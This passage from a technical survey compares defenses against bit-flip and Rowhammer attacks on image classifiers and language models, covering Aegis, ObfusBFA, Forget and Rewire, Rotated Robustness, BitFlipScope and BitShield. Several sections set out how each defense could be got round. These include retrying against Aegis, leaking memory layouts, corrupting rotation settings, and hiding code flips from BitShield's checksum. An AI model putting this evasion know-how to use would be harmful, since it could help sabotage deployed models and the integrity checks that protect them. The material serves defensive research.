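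For the last row, the program searched for up to 160 damaging flips at every training step and trained the network with those flips applied. Rakin and colleagues had concluded that training with flipped bits fails, so the gains in the table partly correct that conclusion, at least for a small network. The gains don't carry over well to a harder task. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 240 chosen flips pushed the error rate above 96% whichever of these methods Stutz and colleagues used.

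Measured robustness also depends heavily on the choice of attack. Stutz and colleagues wrote their own, partly because progressive bit search was too slow to run at every training step. Against the network with clipping alone, 320 flips by progressive bit search raised the error rate to 25.0%, while their own attack raised it to 60.8%. Both attacks damage the network as a whole and don't try to change the answer for a few chosen inputs while leaving the rest intact.

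### Output code matching

Özdenizci and Legenstein, in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching* (2022), tried to make such selective attacks harder. An ordinary classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. Each output has its own row of weights in the last layer. An attacker who wants the network to mistake dogs for cats can flip bits in the cat row, which leaves the outputs for all other classes unchanged.

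Output code matching removes this separation. The network has N outputs between −1 and 1, and each class has a codeword of N values, each −1 or 1. Training pulls the outputs towards the codeword of the correct class. To classify an image, the program multiplies the outputs by each class's codeword, position by position, and adds up the products to get that class's score. It then picks the class with the highest score. Özdenizci and Legenstein take the codewords from a Hadamard matrix, so any two agree in exactly half of their positions.

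In a simplified example with four outputs, an attacker makes the network classify dogs as cats by forcing the second and fourth outputs to 1.

| Image | Codeword | Outputs after the attack | Scores for cat, dog, ship, truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| dog | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| ship | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 2, −2, 2, 2 |
| truck | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 2, −2, 2, 2 |

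The attack works on dog images, but the network can no longer tell ships, trucks and cats apart. A careful attacker would choose weights that mainly affect how dogs are classified, which takes more flips. Longer codewords raise the number further. With 64 outputs, two codewords differ in 32 positions, and the attacker has to reverse at least 17 of them to make the network choose the wrong class.

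Özdenizci and Legenstein tested two attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-20. T-BFA makes the network assign a whole class of images to another class. TA-LBF is the single-image attack that clustering failed to stop. "Other images" is the accuracy on images whose classification the attacker wanted to leave unchanged.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Class attack: flips | Other images | Single-image attack: flips | Success | Other images |
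|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 28 | 84.4% | 5 | 100% | 88.1% |
| Clustered weights | 91.1% | 75 | 76.8% | 18 | 100% | 87.6% |
| 16 outputs | 90.7% | 96 | 53.2% | 31 | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| 64 outputs | 90.3% | 282 | 46.4% | 74 | 72.4% | 84.1% |

The class attack still succeeded on more than 99% of its targets in every version. It needed ten times as many flips against 64 outputs as against the ordinary network, and it lowered accuracy enough that an owner who measured it would notice. The single-image attack remained fairly hard to notice, lowering accuracy on other images by about 6 points, compared with 4 on the ordinary network.

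Output codes protect a network more than extra width does. In a test with 100 classes, doubling the width of an ordinary network raised the number of flips the class attack needed only from 10 to 16, but 128 coded outputs on the narrower network raised it to 121. On ImageNet, attacks on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 outputs needed 145 flips on average instead of 8, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 73.3%. A typical attack probably took far fewer than 145 flips. The paper lists a spread of 366 flips around that average, so a few attacks that needed many more must have raised it.

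Özdenizci and Legenstein assumed that the attacker knows the codewords, so the defense doesn't rely on a secret. But their attacks may not be the strongest possible. The attacks search for flips that move the outputs towards the complete codeword of the wrong class, although the attacker only needs the wrong class's score to be higher than the right one's. An attack aimed directly at the gap between the two scores might need fewer flips. This worry is realistic because, as Özdenizci and Legenstein acknowledge, adaptive attacks have already defeated output codes as a defense against manipulated inputs.

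The method needs training data, but an owner can start from a trained model. For ImageNet, Özdenizci and Legenstein took a network trained for 100 passes through the data, replaced its last layer, and trained it for another 60.

### How Aegis works

Aegis keeps all the weights of the original network and adds small classifiers to its inner layers. Each classifier has two layers and predicts the class from what the network has computed so far. Such classifiers, known as early exits, are an established way to save time, because the network can stop processing an easy image as soon as one of them is confident enough.

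With fixed exits, however, most images leave at the same few exits, which an attacker can then target. In a VGG16 trained on 100 classes, more than 75% of images left through just three exits. Aegis therefore picks a few exits at random for each image, usually three, and uses the prediction from the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold, typically 95%. If none does, it uses the prediction from the last of the chosen exits. In a network with 15 exits, the final layer is among the three chosen only 20% of the time, so flips in that layer usually have no effect.

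Flips in an early layer can still affect every exit after it. To reduce this, the owner copies the network and flips the bits with the largest gradients in the copy, recalculating the gradients after each round. The owner then trains the inner classifiers on the layer outputs of both the intact network and the damaged copy, so that they learn to give the right answer from either. The original network doesn't change.

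### Results for ordinary and adaptive attacks

Aegis tests two networks, ResNet-32 and VGG16, on four image datasets and allows the attacker 50 flips. Besides TBT and the single-image attack, it uses ProFlip, which also plants a backdoor but can flip bits in any layer.

In the adaptive versions, the attacker knows everything about Aegis except the random numbers. The attacker adds up the loss over all exits and looks for flips that work whichever exit the image takes. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the eight combinations of network and image set.

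| Attack | No defense | Fixed exits | Aegis | Fixed exits, adaptive | Aegis, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 38% | 17% | 72% | 41% |
| Single image | 81% | 26% | 10% | 93% | 31% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 53% | 22% | 75% | 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, Aegis reduces the attack success rate by a factor of 5 to 10, which roughly fits the results for ordinary attacks. Against an attacker who knows the defense, the factor is 2 to 2.6. In the worst case, the single-image attack on ResNet-32 with CIFAR-10, 61% of attempts succeeded. Fixed exits give almost no protection in that setting, so choosing exits at random is clearly worthwhile.

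With 500 flips, ordinary ProFlip succeeded 58% of the time against Aegis on a VGG16 with 100 classes, while the other two ordinary attacks stayed below 13%. The team also tried a ProFlip attack limited to the first three layers, which nearly every exit depends on. It did better than the adaptive ProFlip attack in six of the eight combinations, with success rates between 23% and 52%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 28 points, though a backdoor that lowers accuracy by 6 points might go unnoticed for some time.

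In a test on real memory, ten Rowhammer flips planted a TBT backdoor that worked on 77.8% of images in an unprotected ResNet-32 and on 2.0% in one protected by Aegis. The adaptive attacks ran only in simulation.

Aegis lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points. It adds about 7 megabytes to a 58-megabyte VGG16 and roughly triples the size of a small ResNet-32, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. The network runs faster, though, because most images exit before the last layer. On two small devices, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi, the average running time fell to between 46% and 59% of the original. According to *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), deep learning compilers don't support random exits, so Aegis is harder to use on a network compiled into machine code.

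There seems to be no published attack that breaks Aegis. The closest thing to an independent test is a University of Toronto student project, *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024). It applied the defense to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify very easily. In ResNet-32, the exits were concentrated in the early layers. Aegis always uses the first confident exit among the candidates, so an easy image tends to leave early, and an attacker again knows which layers to target. An owner should therefore measure where images exit on the actual task and adjust the settings.

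Saragih and colleagues also compared training on flipped weights with a simpler method, which trained the inner classifiers on rotated, shifted and blurred images. ProFlip had a lower success rate against the simpler method on all four networks, for example 11.5% instead of 22.4%. The comparison used only the ordinary ProFlip attack, so it doesn't show which kind of training works better against an adaptive one.

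### ObfusBFA: moving the critical weights

ObfusBFA, the defense by Yan and colleagues, leaves a weight's effect on the answer alone and hides its position in memory. It requires no retraining. The program first ranks all weights by the size of their gradients and lists the highest as critical. It then inserts parts that do nothing:

- A dummy layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix, which leaves every number unchanged.
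- A dummy neuron has only zeros as weights, both coming in and going out.

These parts take up space and push the real weights to other addresses. Suppose each neuron in a layer has 64 inputs, so its weights fill 64 bytes. Adding one dummy neuron to the previous layer gives every neuron a 65th input. The second neuron's weights then start one byte later, the third's two bytes later, and so on.

The program always inserts dummy parts near critical weights and sometimes elsewhere. It then ranks the weights again and starts over if any critical address is unchanged. The model gets a new random layout each time it loads. ObfusBFA protects compiled code in a similar way, by inserting instructions that do nothing.

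The network's answers stay the same apart from rounding, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. A ResNet-20 ran 6.6% slower. Ten flips that had reduced a ResNet-50 to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet had no measurable effect after the critical weights had moved. On five networks, the class attack succeeded on at most 21.4% of its targets, TBT on at most 8.1%, and the single-image attack on at most 2.7%. Without the defense, the success rates were 77% to 100%.

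Yan and colleagues compare these rates with those from the Aegis paper and conclude that ObfusBFA does better. The comparison is unfair to Aegis because the attackers in its tests flipped exactly the bits they had chosen, whereas those in the ObfusBFA tests chose bits for the original layout and then flipped whichever bits had moved into those positions.

For the adaptive test, Yan and colleagues let the attacker flip more bits, including every bit up to 11 positions on either side of each original target. Accuracy stayed above 74% on all five networks, and no targeted attack succeeded on more than 22.9% of its targets. But 11 bits cover little more than one 8-bit weight in each direction. A single dummy neuron in the example above adds 64 bytes to its own layer, which moves every later layer by at least that much, and a dummy layer for 64 channels adds 4,096 weights. The attacker was therefore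 mostly flipping bits in the wrong place, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who works out where the weights could have moved.

### Retries, averaging and leaked layouts

A defender can lower the network's sensitivity, so that each flip does less harm, or add unpredictability, so that the attacker doesn't know which flips will do harm. Clipping, training on flipped bits and output codes all lower sensitivity. Their protection doesn't depend on a secret, so an attacker can overcome it only with more flips or a better search. ObfusBFA relies entirely on unpredictability.

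Aegis combines random exits with training on flipped weights. On VGG16, averaged over the four image datasets, adaptive ProFlip succeeded 83% of the time with fixed exits, 48% with random exits, and 38% with random exits and training on flipped weights together. Most of the benefit therefore came from the random exits.

That benefit remains even when the attacker averages over the randomness. Adding up the loss over all exits already does this approximately, since Aegis spreads images fairly evenly among them. The attacker can predict how often each exit will be used, but still has to corrupt many exits with the same 50 flips. More flips or a better way to attack the shared early layers would weaken the protection.

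Retrying is a bigger problem for Aegis. The flips stay in memory, while the program draws new exits for every image. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, an attacker who showed the same picture to a face scanner five times would get through with a probability of

1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90%

The real figure may be lower, because the measured rates are averages over many images, and the attack may fail on some images at every exit. If the defender ran each image three times and took a majority vote, a 37% chance would fall only to 31%. Limiting the number of attempts would help more.

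Retrying is harder against ObfusBFA, because the layout stays the same until the model reloads and testing another guess means hammering another set of memory cells. An attacker can still run the public algorithm thousands of times on their own computer and pick the addresses where a flip does the most damage on average. If the layouts vary widely, no address stands out and the attack is little better than random flipping, which networks with 8-bit weights usually tolerate. But some weights may hardly move. For instance, if the program adds its dummy neurons at the end of a layer, the weights of the first layer stay where they were, and Stutz and colleagues found that layer especially vulnerable. Yan and colleagues don't report how widely the addresses vary or test this kind of attack.

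A leak would defeat ObfusBFA. The weights don't change, so an attacker who can read a short stretch of the model's memory could recognize the values and calculate how far they have moved. Rowhammer can reveal stored bits as well as flip them, and the DeepSteal attack used it to read bits of a network's weights. Yan and colleagues recommend a new layout about every ten minutes and argue that the attacker needs longer than that. But the Aegis team needed tens to hundreds of seconds per flip, and at one flip per minute, an attacker could make ten before the layout changed. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the class attack needed only three flips on a ResNet-32 and seven on a ResNet-50. A new layout every minute would be safer, and because generating one takes only seconds, an owner with a spare copy of a small model could do this.

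All of these tests used image classifiers. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) argues that defenses built for such networks don't transfer well to agents based on language models. Its experiment also casts doubt on hiding or protecting a fixed list of critical bits. The defender knew exactly which bits the attack would choose, but blocking all of them did not stop it.

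## Forget and Rewire and Rotated Robustness: defenses for large language models

Binary weights, clipping and output codes all require training, which makes them hard to apply to a large language model. Training with the usual optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so training a model with 7 billion weights takes about 112 gigabytes before processing any text. The finished model runs in 7 gigabytes with 8-bit weights. Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024) add in *Forget and Rewire* that few defenders have the large datasets that fine-tuning requires.

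Some researchers still fine-tune the model. Chen et al. (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, propose FlipGuard, which protects the exponent bits and trains the model to correct its own errors. Under bit flips, it lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 36 points compared with an unprotected model. But they report results only for GPT-2 and BERT, which date from 2019 and 2018 and are much smaller than current models.

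Forget and Rewire and Rotated Robustness both modify a trained model without retraining it. Both build on the observation that a bit flip does more damage in some places than in others.

### Extreme activations

A language model consists mostly of linear layers, which multiply a vector of activations by a matrix of weights. Each position in the vector is called a channel. If a flip changes one weight, then

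output error = activation × change in weight

so the same flip does more damage in a channel with a large activation. In language models, a few channels persistently carry activations many times larger than the rest.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen traced the single bit flips that severely degraded OPT-125M in their random-error tests to such a channel. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one. The flips responsible hit weights that multiply channel 706 of one layer. That channel's activation reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. With a scale factor of 0.002, flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by 0.256, so the output error is at most 0.05 in an ordinary channel but about 1.5 in channel 706.

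Liu and Chen also traced one ruinous bit flip in Llama-2-7B and one in Qwen2.5-7B. Each hit the most active channel in its layer, where activations peaked at 9.4 in Llama and 141 in Qwen.

However, a large activation is not enough to make a flip ruinous. The layer in OPT-125M has 3,072 weights for channel 706. At the error rate of 3 in 10,000, about 60% of trials should flip the top bit of at least one of these weights, yet only 5% of trials failed. The damage must also depend on what later layers do with the error.

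### Forget and Rewire

Some neurons have activations close to zero on nearly every input, so the weights that carry their output to the next layer have almost no effect. Forget and Rewire overwrites one of these idle weights with a copy of an important weight, then splits the important activation between the two.

Suppose three neurons with activations 6, 0 and 4 feed into one output through the stored weights 20, 9 and 15. The output is

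6 × 20 + 0 × 9 + 4 × 15 = 180

The defense replaces the 9 with a second 20 and sends half of the first activation through each copy:

3 × 20 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 15 = 180

The output is the same, but flipping a top bit now has a different effect.

| Weight | Activation before | Error from a flip | Activation after | Error from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 768 | 3 | 384 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 3 | 384 |
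| Third | 4 | 512 | 4 | 512 |

An attacker who ranks the bits by gradient will now choose one in the third weight, and flipping it does a third less damage than flipping the one in the first weight did originally. The attacker has to flip both copies to cause the original error of 768 through the first neuron.

The owner repeats this for one important weight after another and recalculates the gradients each time. An important weight can also have several copies. Nazari and colleagues typically rewired 10% to 15% of the parameters in each layer.

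They tested three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know about the defense and chooses flips using an unmodified copy of the model. The second can calculate gradients on the protected model but doesn't know which weights have copies. The table shows how many flips these two needed to lower the accuracy of small image transformers by about 27 to 37 points.

| Images | Attacker | Flips, no defense | Flips, rewired |
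|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | first | 75 | 282 |
| MNIST | second | 38 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | first | 112 | 371 |
| CIFAR-10 | second | 86 | 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | first | 108 | 562 |
| CIFAR-100 | second | 89 | 370 |

The third attacker knows the complete rewiring plan. In a separate test with a smaller target of a 10% loss of accuracy, this attacker needed 1.68 times as many flips as on an unprotected model. This is the safest figure to rely on. Nazari and colleagues consider such an attacker very rare because the owner keeps the plan in secure storage. But an attacker who has the openly published original can compare it with the protected model to see which weights have changed, just as a comparison could reveal NeuroPots' decoys.

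Rewiring lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points, made the models 2.7% to 9.3% larger, and slowed them by up to 2.5% on the researchers' graphics cards. Finding the weights to rewire in BERT-large, which has 334 million parameters, took 237 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 7-billion-parameter model would take about seven months on the same hardware. BERT-large was the only language model tested, and the version used labels words in a text rather than generating text.

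Forget and Rewire does little for models with floating-point weights. A flipped exponent bit can multiply a weight by 10^38, and halving the activation makes no practical difference to an error of that size. Nazari and colleagues argue that attackers avoid such flips because the model then returns invalid numbers, which its owner would notice. But an attacker who only wants to interrupt the service might not mind being noticed.

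### Rotating the activations

Rotated Robustness spreads out the extreme activations of a whole layer at once. Let X be the activations, W the weights and Q an orthogonal matrix, which means that multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing. Then

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The owner calculates QᵀW once, converts it to 8-bit integers and stores it in place of W. When the model runs, the program multiplies the activations by Q before using the stored weights, so the outputs stay the same except for rounding. HammerDodger's reordering of channels is a special case of this identity that moves each channel to a new position but keeps it intact, whereas Rotated Robustness mixes the channels.

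The smallest useful example has two channels:

Q = (1/√2) × [1, 1; 1, −1]

(a, b)Q = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

An extreme activation a next to a zero becomes

(a, 0)Q = (a/√2, a/√2)

If a = 6 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, the output without rotation is 6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 3. With rotation, both activations are 6/√2 ≈ 4.243, and the stored weights are (0.5 + 0.3)/√2 ≈ 0.566 and (0.5 − 0.3)/√2 ≈ 0.141. The output is still 4.243 × 0.566 + 4.243 × 0.141 ≈ 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.

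Now suppose a flip changes one stored weight by 0.256.

| Flipped weight | Output error without rotation | Output error with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| Second | 0 | 1.09 |

The rotation makes the worst flip less harmful and the harmless flip more harmful. The average squared error stays the same, because the squares of the activations add up to 36 before and after. The rotation still helps because a large network tolerates many mildly harmful flips much better than a few ruinous ones.

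Spreading an activation over two channels doesn't shrink it much, so the program repeats the step with pairs of pairs and so on. After k rounds, a lone activation a has become 2^k activations of size a/√(2^k). Llama-2-7B has 4,096 channels in the layer with the ruinous flip, so 12 rounds spread an activation over all of them. The peak of 9.4 then shrinks to 9.4/64, or about 0.15. This works well because extreme channels are rare. If two extreme activations were next to each other, such as (6, 6), they would become (8.5, 0), which has a larger peak.

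To save time, Rotated Robustness puts channels with lower peak activations through fewer rounds of mixing. The owner runs sample text through the model, records each channel's peak activation and sorts the channels by it. Channels with extreme peaks, roughly those more than six standard deviations above the average, should go through every round. Those with the lowest peaks need only a few. With 4,096 channels, the minimum is 5 rounds, which mixes channels in groups of 32.

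A plain Hadamard rotation puts every channel through every round, so it needs no sample text. QuaRot, a method for quantizing language models, already uses one to reduce rounding error. Extreme activations make it hard to store the other values accurately in a few bits, and the rotation spreads them out. Liu and Chen included QuaRot's rotation in their comparison to find out how much protection any rotation would give.

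### Flips chosen by progressive bit search

In Liu and Chen's 100-flip test, Rotated Robustness lasted at least as long as every other defense on all eight language models. The attacker could calculate gradients on the rotated weights. With RADAR, all eight models passed a perplexity of 100 during the test. Without a defense, they lasted only 2 to 18 flips.

The table shows the perplexity of four models protected by Rotated Robustness.

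| Model | 30 flips | 50 flips | 75 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 42.35 | 64.84 | 93.92 | 139.35 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.07 | 11.07 | 11.09 | 32.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.20 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.25 | 6.35 | 6.57 | 6.84 |

Both 7-billion-parameter models barely changed. Without any flips, the unprotected versions have a perplexity of 5.18 and 6.13.

Plain Hadamard rotation did as well as Rotated Robustness on the larger models but eventually failed on small ones. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly with Rotated Robustness and 71.25% with the plain rotation. The plain rotation was one point ahead on two reasoning tests. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since each test had only 100 to 400 questions.

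The advantage on small models depends on a setting that controls how many channels get extra mixing. SmolLM2-360M ended with the perplexity of 32.97 shown in the table at the best of three values, but rose above 3 million at the next value. Liu and Chen chose the setting for small models after running the same attack on two of them, so the owner of a different small model might not get the same benefit.

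Sorting the channels matters if the program mixes them unequally. When Liu and Chen assigned channels to the rounds at random, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 flips was 181,000 instead of 5.31. This shows that partial mixing has to include the extreme channels, but not that it protects better than a full rotation.

Forget and Rewire did poorly in an earlier version of the study, which used a simpler rotation that spread only the extreme channels. With Forget and Rewire, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose above 2,000 within 10 flips, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose above 100,000 within 16. Rewiring also raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.03 to 8.00 before any bit had flipped.

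The current comparison is not quite fair to Forget and Rewire, because Liu and Chen rewired only 0.05% of the weights. Rewiring 10%, as Nazari and colleagues did, would probably protect the model better. But rewiring 0.05% already requires a list of rewired positions that adds 1.4% to the model's size. If the list grew in proportion, rewiring 10% would make it almost three times as large as the model.

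### Random errors

At an error rate of 3 in 10,000, no model protected by Rotated Robustness failed in 1,000 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. The result is therefore evidence that the defense helps the more fragile models, which failed in up to 3.4% of trials without it, but not that it helps a model that failed in only 0.1%.

The earlier version of the study ran 2,000 trials per model at the same rate. The table shows the share that failed.

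| Model | No defense | Forget and Rewire | Rotated Robustness, earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 5.35% | 5.40% | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.15% | 0% | 0% |

Forget and Rewire prevented every failure on the largest model but made no difference on the smallest. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the result was four failures against one, too few to draw a conclusion.

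### Rebuilding a known failure

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows every detail of the defense. They took the three ruinous flips described above and calculated which bits this attacker would have to flip in a protected model to cause the same output error. In a rotated model, a change to one original weight corresponds to small changes in hundreds or thousands of stored weights.

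| Model | No defense | Forget and Rewire | Plain Hadamard | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 2,714 | 1,906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 12,341 | 6,133 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 12,264 | 12,197 |

The six flips against Forget and Rewire change the original weight and its copies. On OPT-125M, one flip was still enough. The plain rotation is harder to attack than Rotated Robustness on all three models because it spreads each weight over more of the others.

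Liu and Chen state that these numbers are not a lower bound on the flips other attacks need, and their results confirm this. On OPT-125M, progressive bit search pushed perplexity past 100 with fewer than 100 flips, while rebuilding the known failure takes 1,906. The rebuilt failure is more severe, with a perplexity of 2,870 instead of 139, but an attacker who wants a useless model doesn't need to reproduce one particular error. The flip counts from progressive bit search are therefore a better measure of the protection, and an attack designed for rotated models might need even fewer flips.

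### Storage and running time

Liu and Chen measured all the defenses on an H200 with eight texts at a time. The table shows how much longer the models took to read a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (prefill) and to generate one more token (decode).

| Model | Forget and Rewire: prefill | Decode | Plain Hadamard: prefill | Decode | Rotated Robustness: prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 149% | 51% | 68% | 15% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
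| Llama-3.2-1B | 334% | 92% | 14% | 7.1% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 434% | 118% | 23% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 759% | 221% | 15% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Rotated Robustness adds 0.1% to 0.6% to the model's size, mostly for the list that records the order of the channels. The plain rotation adds less than 0.1%.

Forget and Rewire is slow because a rewired weight receives a different activation than the other weights in its channel do. An ordinary matrix multiplication can't handle this, so the program must correct the affected outputs separately. The figures are for Liu and Chen's own version of the method. Nazari and colleagues acknowledge that models with billions of parameters would need better-optimized code.

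The choice between the two rotations therefore depends mainly on speed. On Qwen2.5-7B, Rotated Robustness adds about 56 milliseconds to reading the eight prompts, while the plain rotation adds about 207. During generation, the two differ by less than a third of a millisecond per step. Anyone running a model with QuaRot's rotation may already have much of this protection, although the tests covered only 8-bit weights and QuaRot mainly targets 4-bit models.

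### Limits of the rotation tests

As in the RADAR tests, the attacker could change only the 8-bit weights of the linear layers. The attacker could not change the word embeddings, normalization weights, scale factors or the rotation's own settings. Liu and Chen say they don't claim to protect the whole model. The rotation settings are an obvious target, because a flip in the stored order of the channels would send an activation to the wrong place every time the model runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, these settings take up only about 6.5 megabytes, so a keyed code could check them quickly.

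Rotated Robustness also assumes that the sample text reveals which channels are extreme. Liu and Chen tested only text models and caution that images may produce large activations in other channels. A plain rotation avoids this problem because it treats all channels alike.

None of the tests involved a targeted attack. Perplexity and general question sets measure overall damage, and a model can do well on both while giving the attacker's answer to a few chosen prompts. Rotation makes it harder to cause a large error with one flip, but a targeted attack may need only a small error in the right direction.

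### Finding and repairing the damage with BitFlipScope

Rotation leaves flipped bits in memory, where they accumulate. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) try to find and repair the damage afterwards, even if the owner has no clean copy of the model.

Their method uses the structure of a language model, which is a stack of similar blocks. Each block reads a vector h, calculates a change F(h) and adds it to the vector:

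new h = h + α × F(h)

Normally α is 1. BitFlipScope varies it between 0.6 and 1.4 for one block at a time and measures the model's loss on a set of multiple-choice questions. Changing α in a healthy block has little effect on the loss, but in a damaged block the loss rises sharply when α increases and falls when α decreases. BitFlipScope adds up the size of these changes for each block and flags a block whose total is far above the median. It then sets that block's α to 0, so the vector passes through unchanged, and repeats the search in case another block is damaged.

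Neighboring blocks in a language model do similar work, so removing a whole block is less drastic than it sounds. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing yields 25%.

| Model | Clean | After one flip | After removing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

The search takes fairly little compute. Testing eight values of α for each of 32 blocks requires 256 runs through the questions, and Karamat and colleagues suggest that two values, or 64 runs, would be enough. In the smaller model, as few as 64 questions were enough to identify the right block.

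If the owner has a clean copy of the model, BitFlipScope runs the clean and damaged versions on the same inputs and looks for the block where their activations start to diverge. It then narrows the search to one part of that block, compares hashes of the weights there and restores the damaged ones. This brought accuracy back to normal in every case. However, an owner who has stored a separate hash for each small group of weights can find the damage without running either version.

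There is still little evidence that a model can be repaired without a clean copy. Karamat and colleagues damaged four blocks in each model, one at a time, and showed in a few further examples that they could locate two damaged blocks at once. Removing a single block lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points. If an attack spread a dozen flips over a dozen blocks, removing them all might leave too little of the model to be useful. The search could also miss a targeted attack that barely changed the loss on the test questions.

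## Attacks on what the defenses leave unprotected: compiled code, biases and scale factors

Liu and Chen let their attacker flip only the 8-bit weights of the linear layers. Most tests of bit-flip defenses use a similarly narrow fault domain, the set of stored bits that the attacker may change. But a running model also depends on program code, biases, normalization weights and scale factors, which usually sit in the same memory. An attacker who can't get past the checks on the weights can flip bits in these instead.

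### One flip in the code

A framework such as PyTorch reads a description of the model and calls library functions to run it. A deep learning compiler such as TVM translates the model into a standalone program, with machine code for every layer stored next to the weights. In *BITSHIELD* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues compiled three image classifiers for several datasets into 13 programs and flipped every bit of their code one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits reduced accuracy to the level of guessing when flipped alone. A ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 had 12,070 such bits out of 343,248, spread throughout the code. About 80% of these bits made the programs give most inputs the same answer.

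One of their examples shows why a single flip is enough. The hexadecimal bytes 89 C3 make an x86 processor copy a number from one register to another. Flipping one bit turns 89 into C9, and the processor then reads the bytes as two instructions. C9 releases the function's working memory, and C3 returns to the calling code, so the program skips the rest of the function. If that function calculates the last layer, the outputs may all stay at zero, and the network picks the same class for every image.

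The same flip can disable a defense. If the rest of the function compares a checksum of the weights with its reference signature, the comparison never runs, so even a hash that detects every change to the weights can't prevent the attack.

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization makes no notable difference to these attacks, but their counts of vulnerable bits are more mixed. The quantized ResNet-50 had 31% more vulnerable bits than the floating-point version, while the quantized GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121 had 60% and 66% fewer. Even so, each program had more than 11,000 bits that could each ruin it if flipped alone.

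Models that run in an ordinary framework are also vulnerable to code attacks. Abumandour and colleagues cite one such attack, FrameFlip, which flips bits in the linear-algebra library that the framework shares with other programs.

### How BitShield works

BitShield adds two kinds of checks while the model is being compiled, without retraining it or changing its weights. The simpler kind is a canary, which runs before each layer, compares a checksum of the program's code with the correct value and halts the program if they differ. An attacker can skip a canary by flipping a bit in the comparison, so BitShield also has a guard that monitors the model's behavior.

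The guard compares the network's output with an output that gives every class the same probability. It measures the distance between the two, calculates the gradient of this distance for each weight in the last layer, and adds up the absolute values of the gradients. For a network that ends in an ordinary linear layer and turns its outputs into probabilities with the usual softmax function, this definition works out to

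guard value = Σ|yᵢ − 1/n| × Σ|hⱼ|

where yᵢ is the probability of class i, n is the number of classes, and the hⱼ are the activations that enter the last layer. The value therefore depends on how confident the answer is and how large the activations are.

Before deployment, the owner runs the training data through the model and records the smallest, average and largest guard values. BitShield widens this range a little to allow for unusual inputs:

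lower limit = smallest − 0.3 × (average − smallest)

upper limit = largest + 0.3 × (largest − average)

If the recorded values run from 40 to 100 with an average of 80, the limits are 28 and 106. The table shows these limits applied to a network with ten classes.

| Situation | Output | Sum of activations | Guard value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | cat 91%, others 1% each | 50 | 81 | no |
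| Last layer skipped | 10% each | 50 | 0 | yes |
| Activations five times too large | dog 91%, others 1% each | 250 | 405 | yes |
| Last layer altered to favor dogs | dog 91%, others 1% each | 50 | 81 | no |

The last row is a weakness. A flip in the last layer that turns a confident right answer into an equally confident wrong one leaves the guard value unchanged. TBT, the backdoor attack from the *Aegis* tests, flips bits in this layer.

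BitShield protects the guard itself by tying its calculation to the code. The program XORs numbers that the guard needs with the correct code checksum, then XORs the result with a freshly calculated checksum. If the code is intact, the two steps cancel out. For example, 0110 XOR 1010 is 1100, and 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110 again. If a flip has changed the fresh checksum to 1011, the result is 0111. The guard then works with wrong numbers, which will probably push its value outside the limits. An attacker has no single comparison to skip, and the compiler spreads the first step over many places in the code.

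The checksum may be easier to evade than the guard. BitShield uses Adler-32, which keeps a plain sum of the bytes and a sum weighted by position. Neither sum changes if one byte rises by 16, another falls by 32 and a third rises by 16, as long as the three are evenly spaced in that order. Each change takes only one bit flip, so an attacker could try to hide a damaging flip with two others in harmless places. The canaries would miss the damage because the checksum would be unchanged, though the guard might still detect it. Chen and colleagues' simulated attackers considered only code bits that raise no alarm when flipped alone, so they could not have found such a combination.

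### BitShield's results

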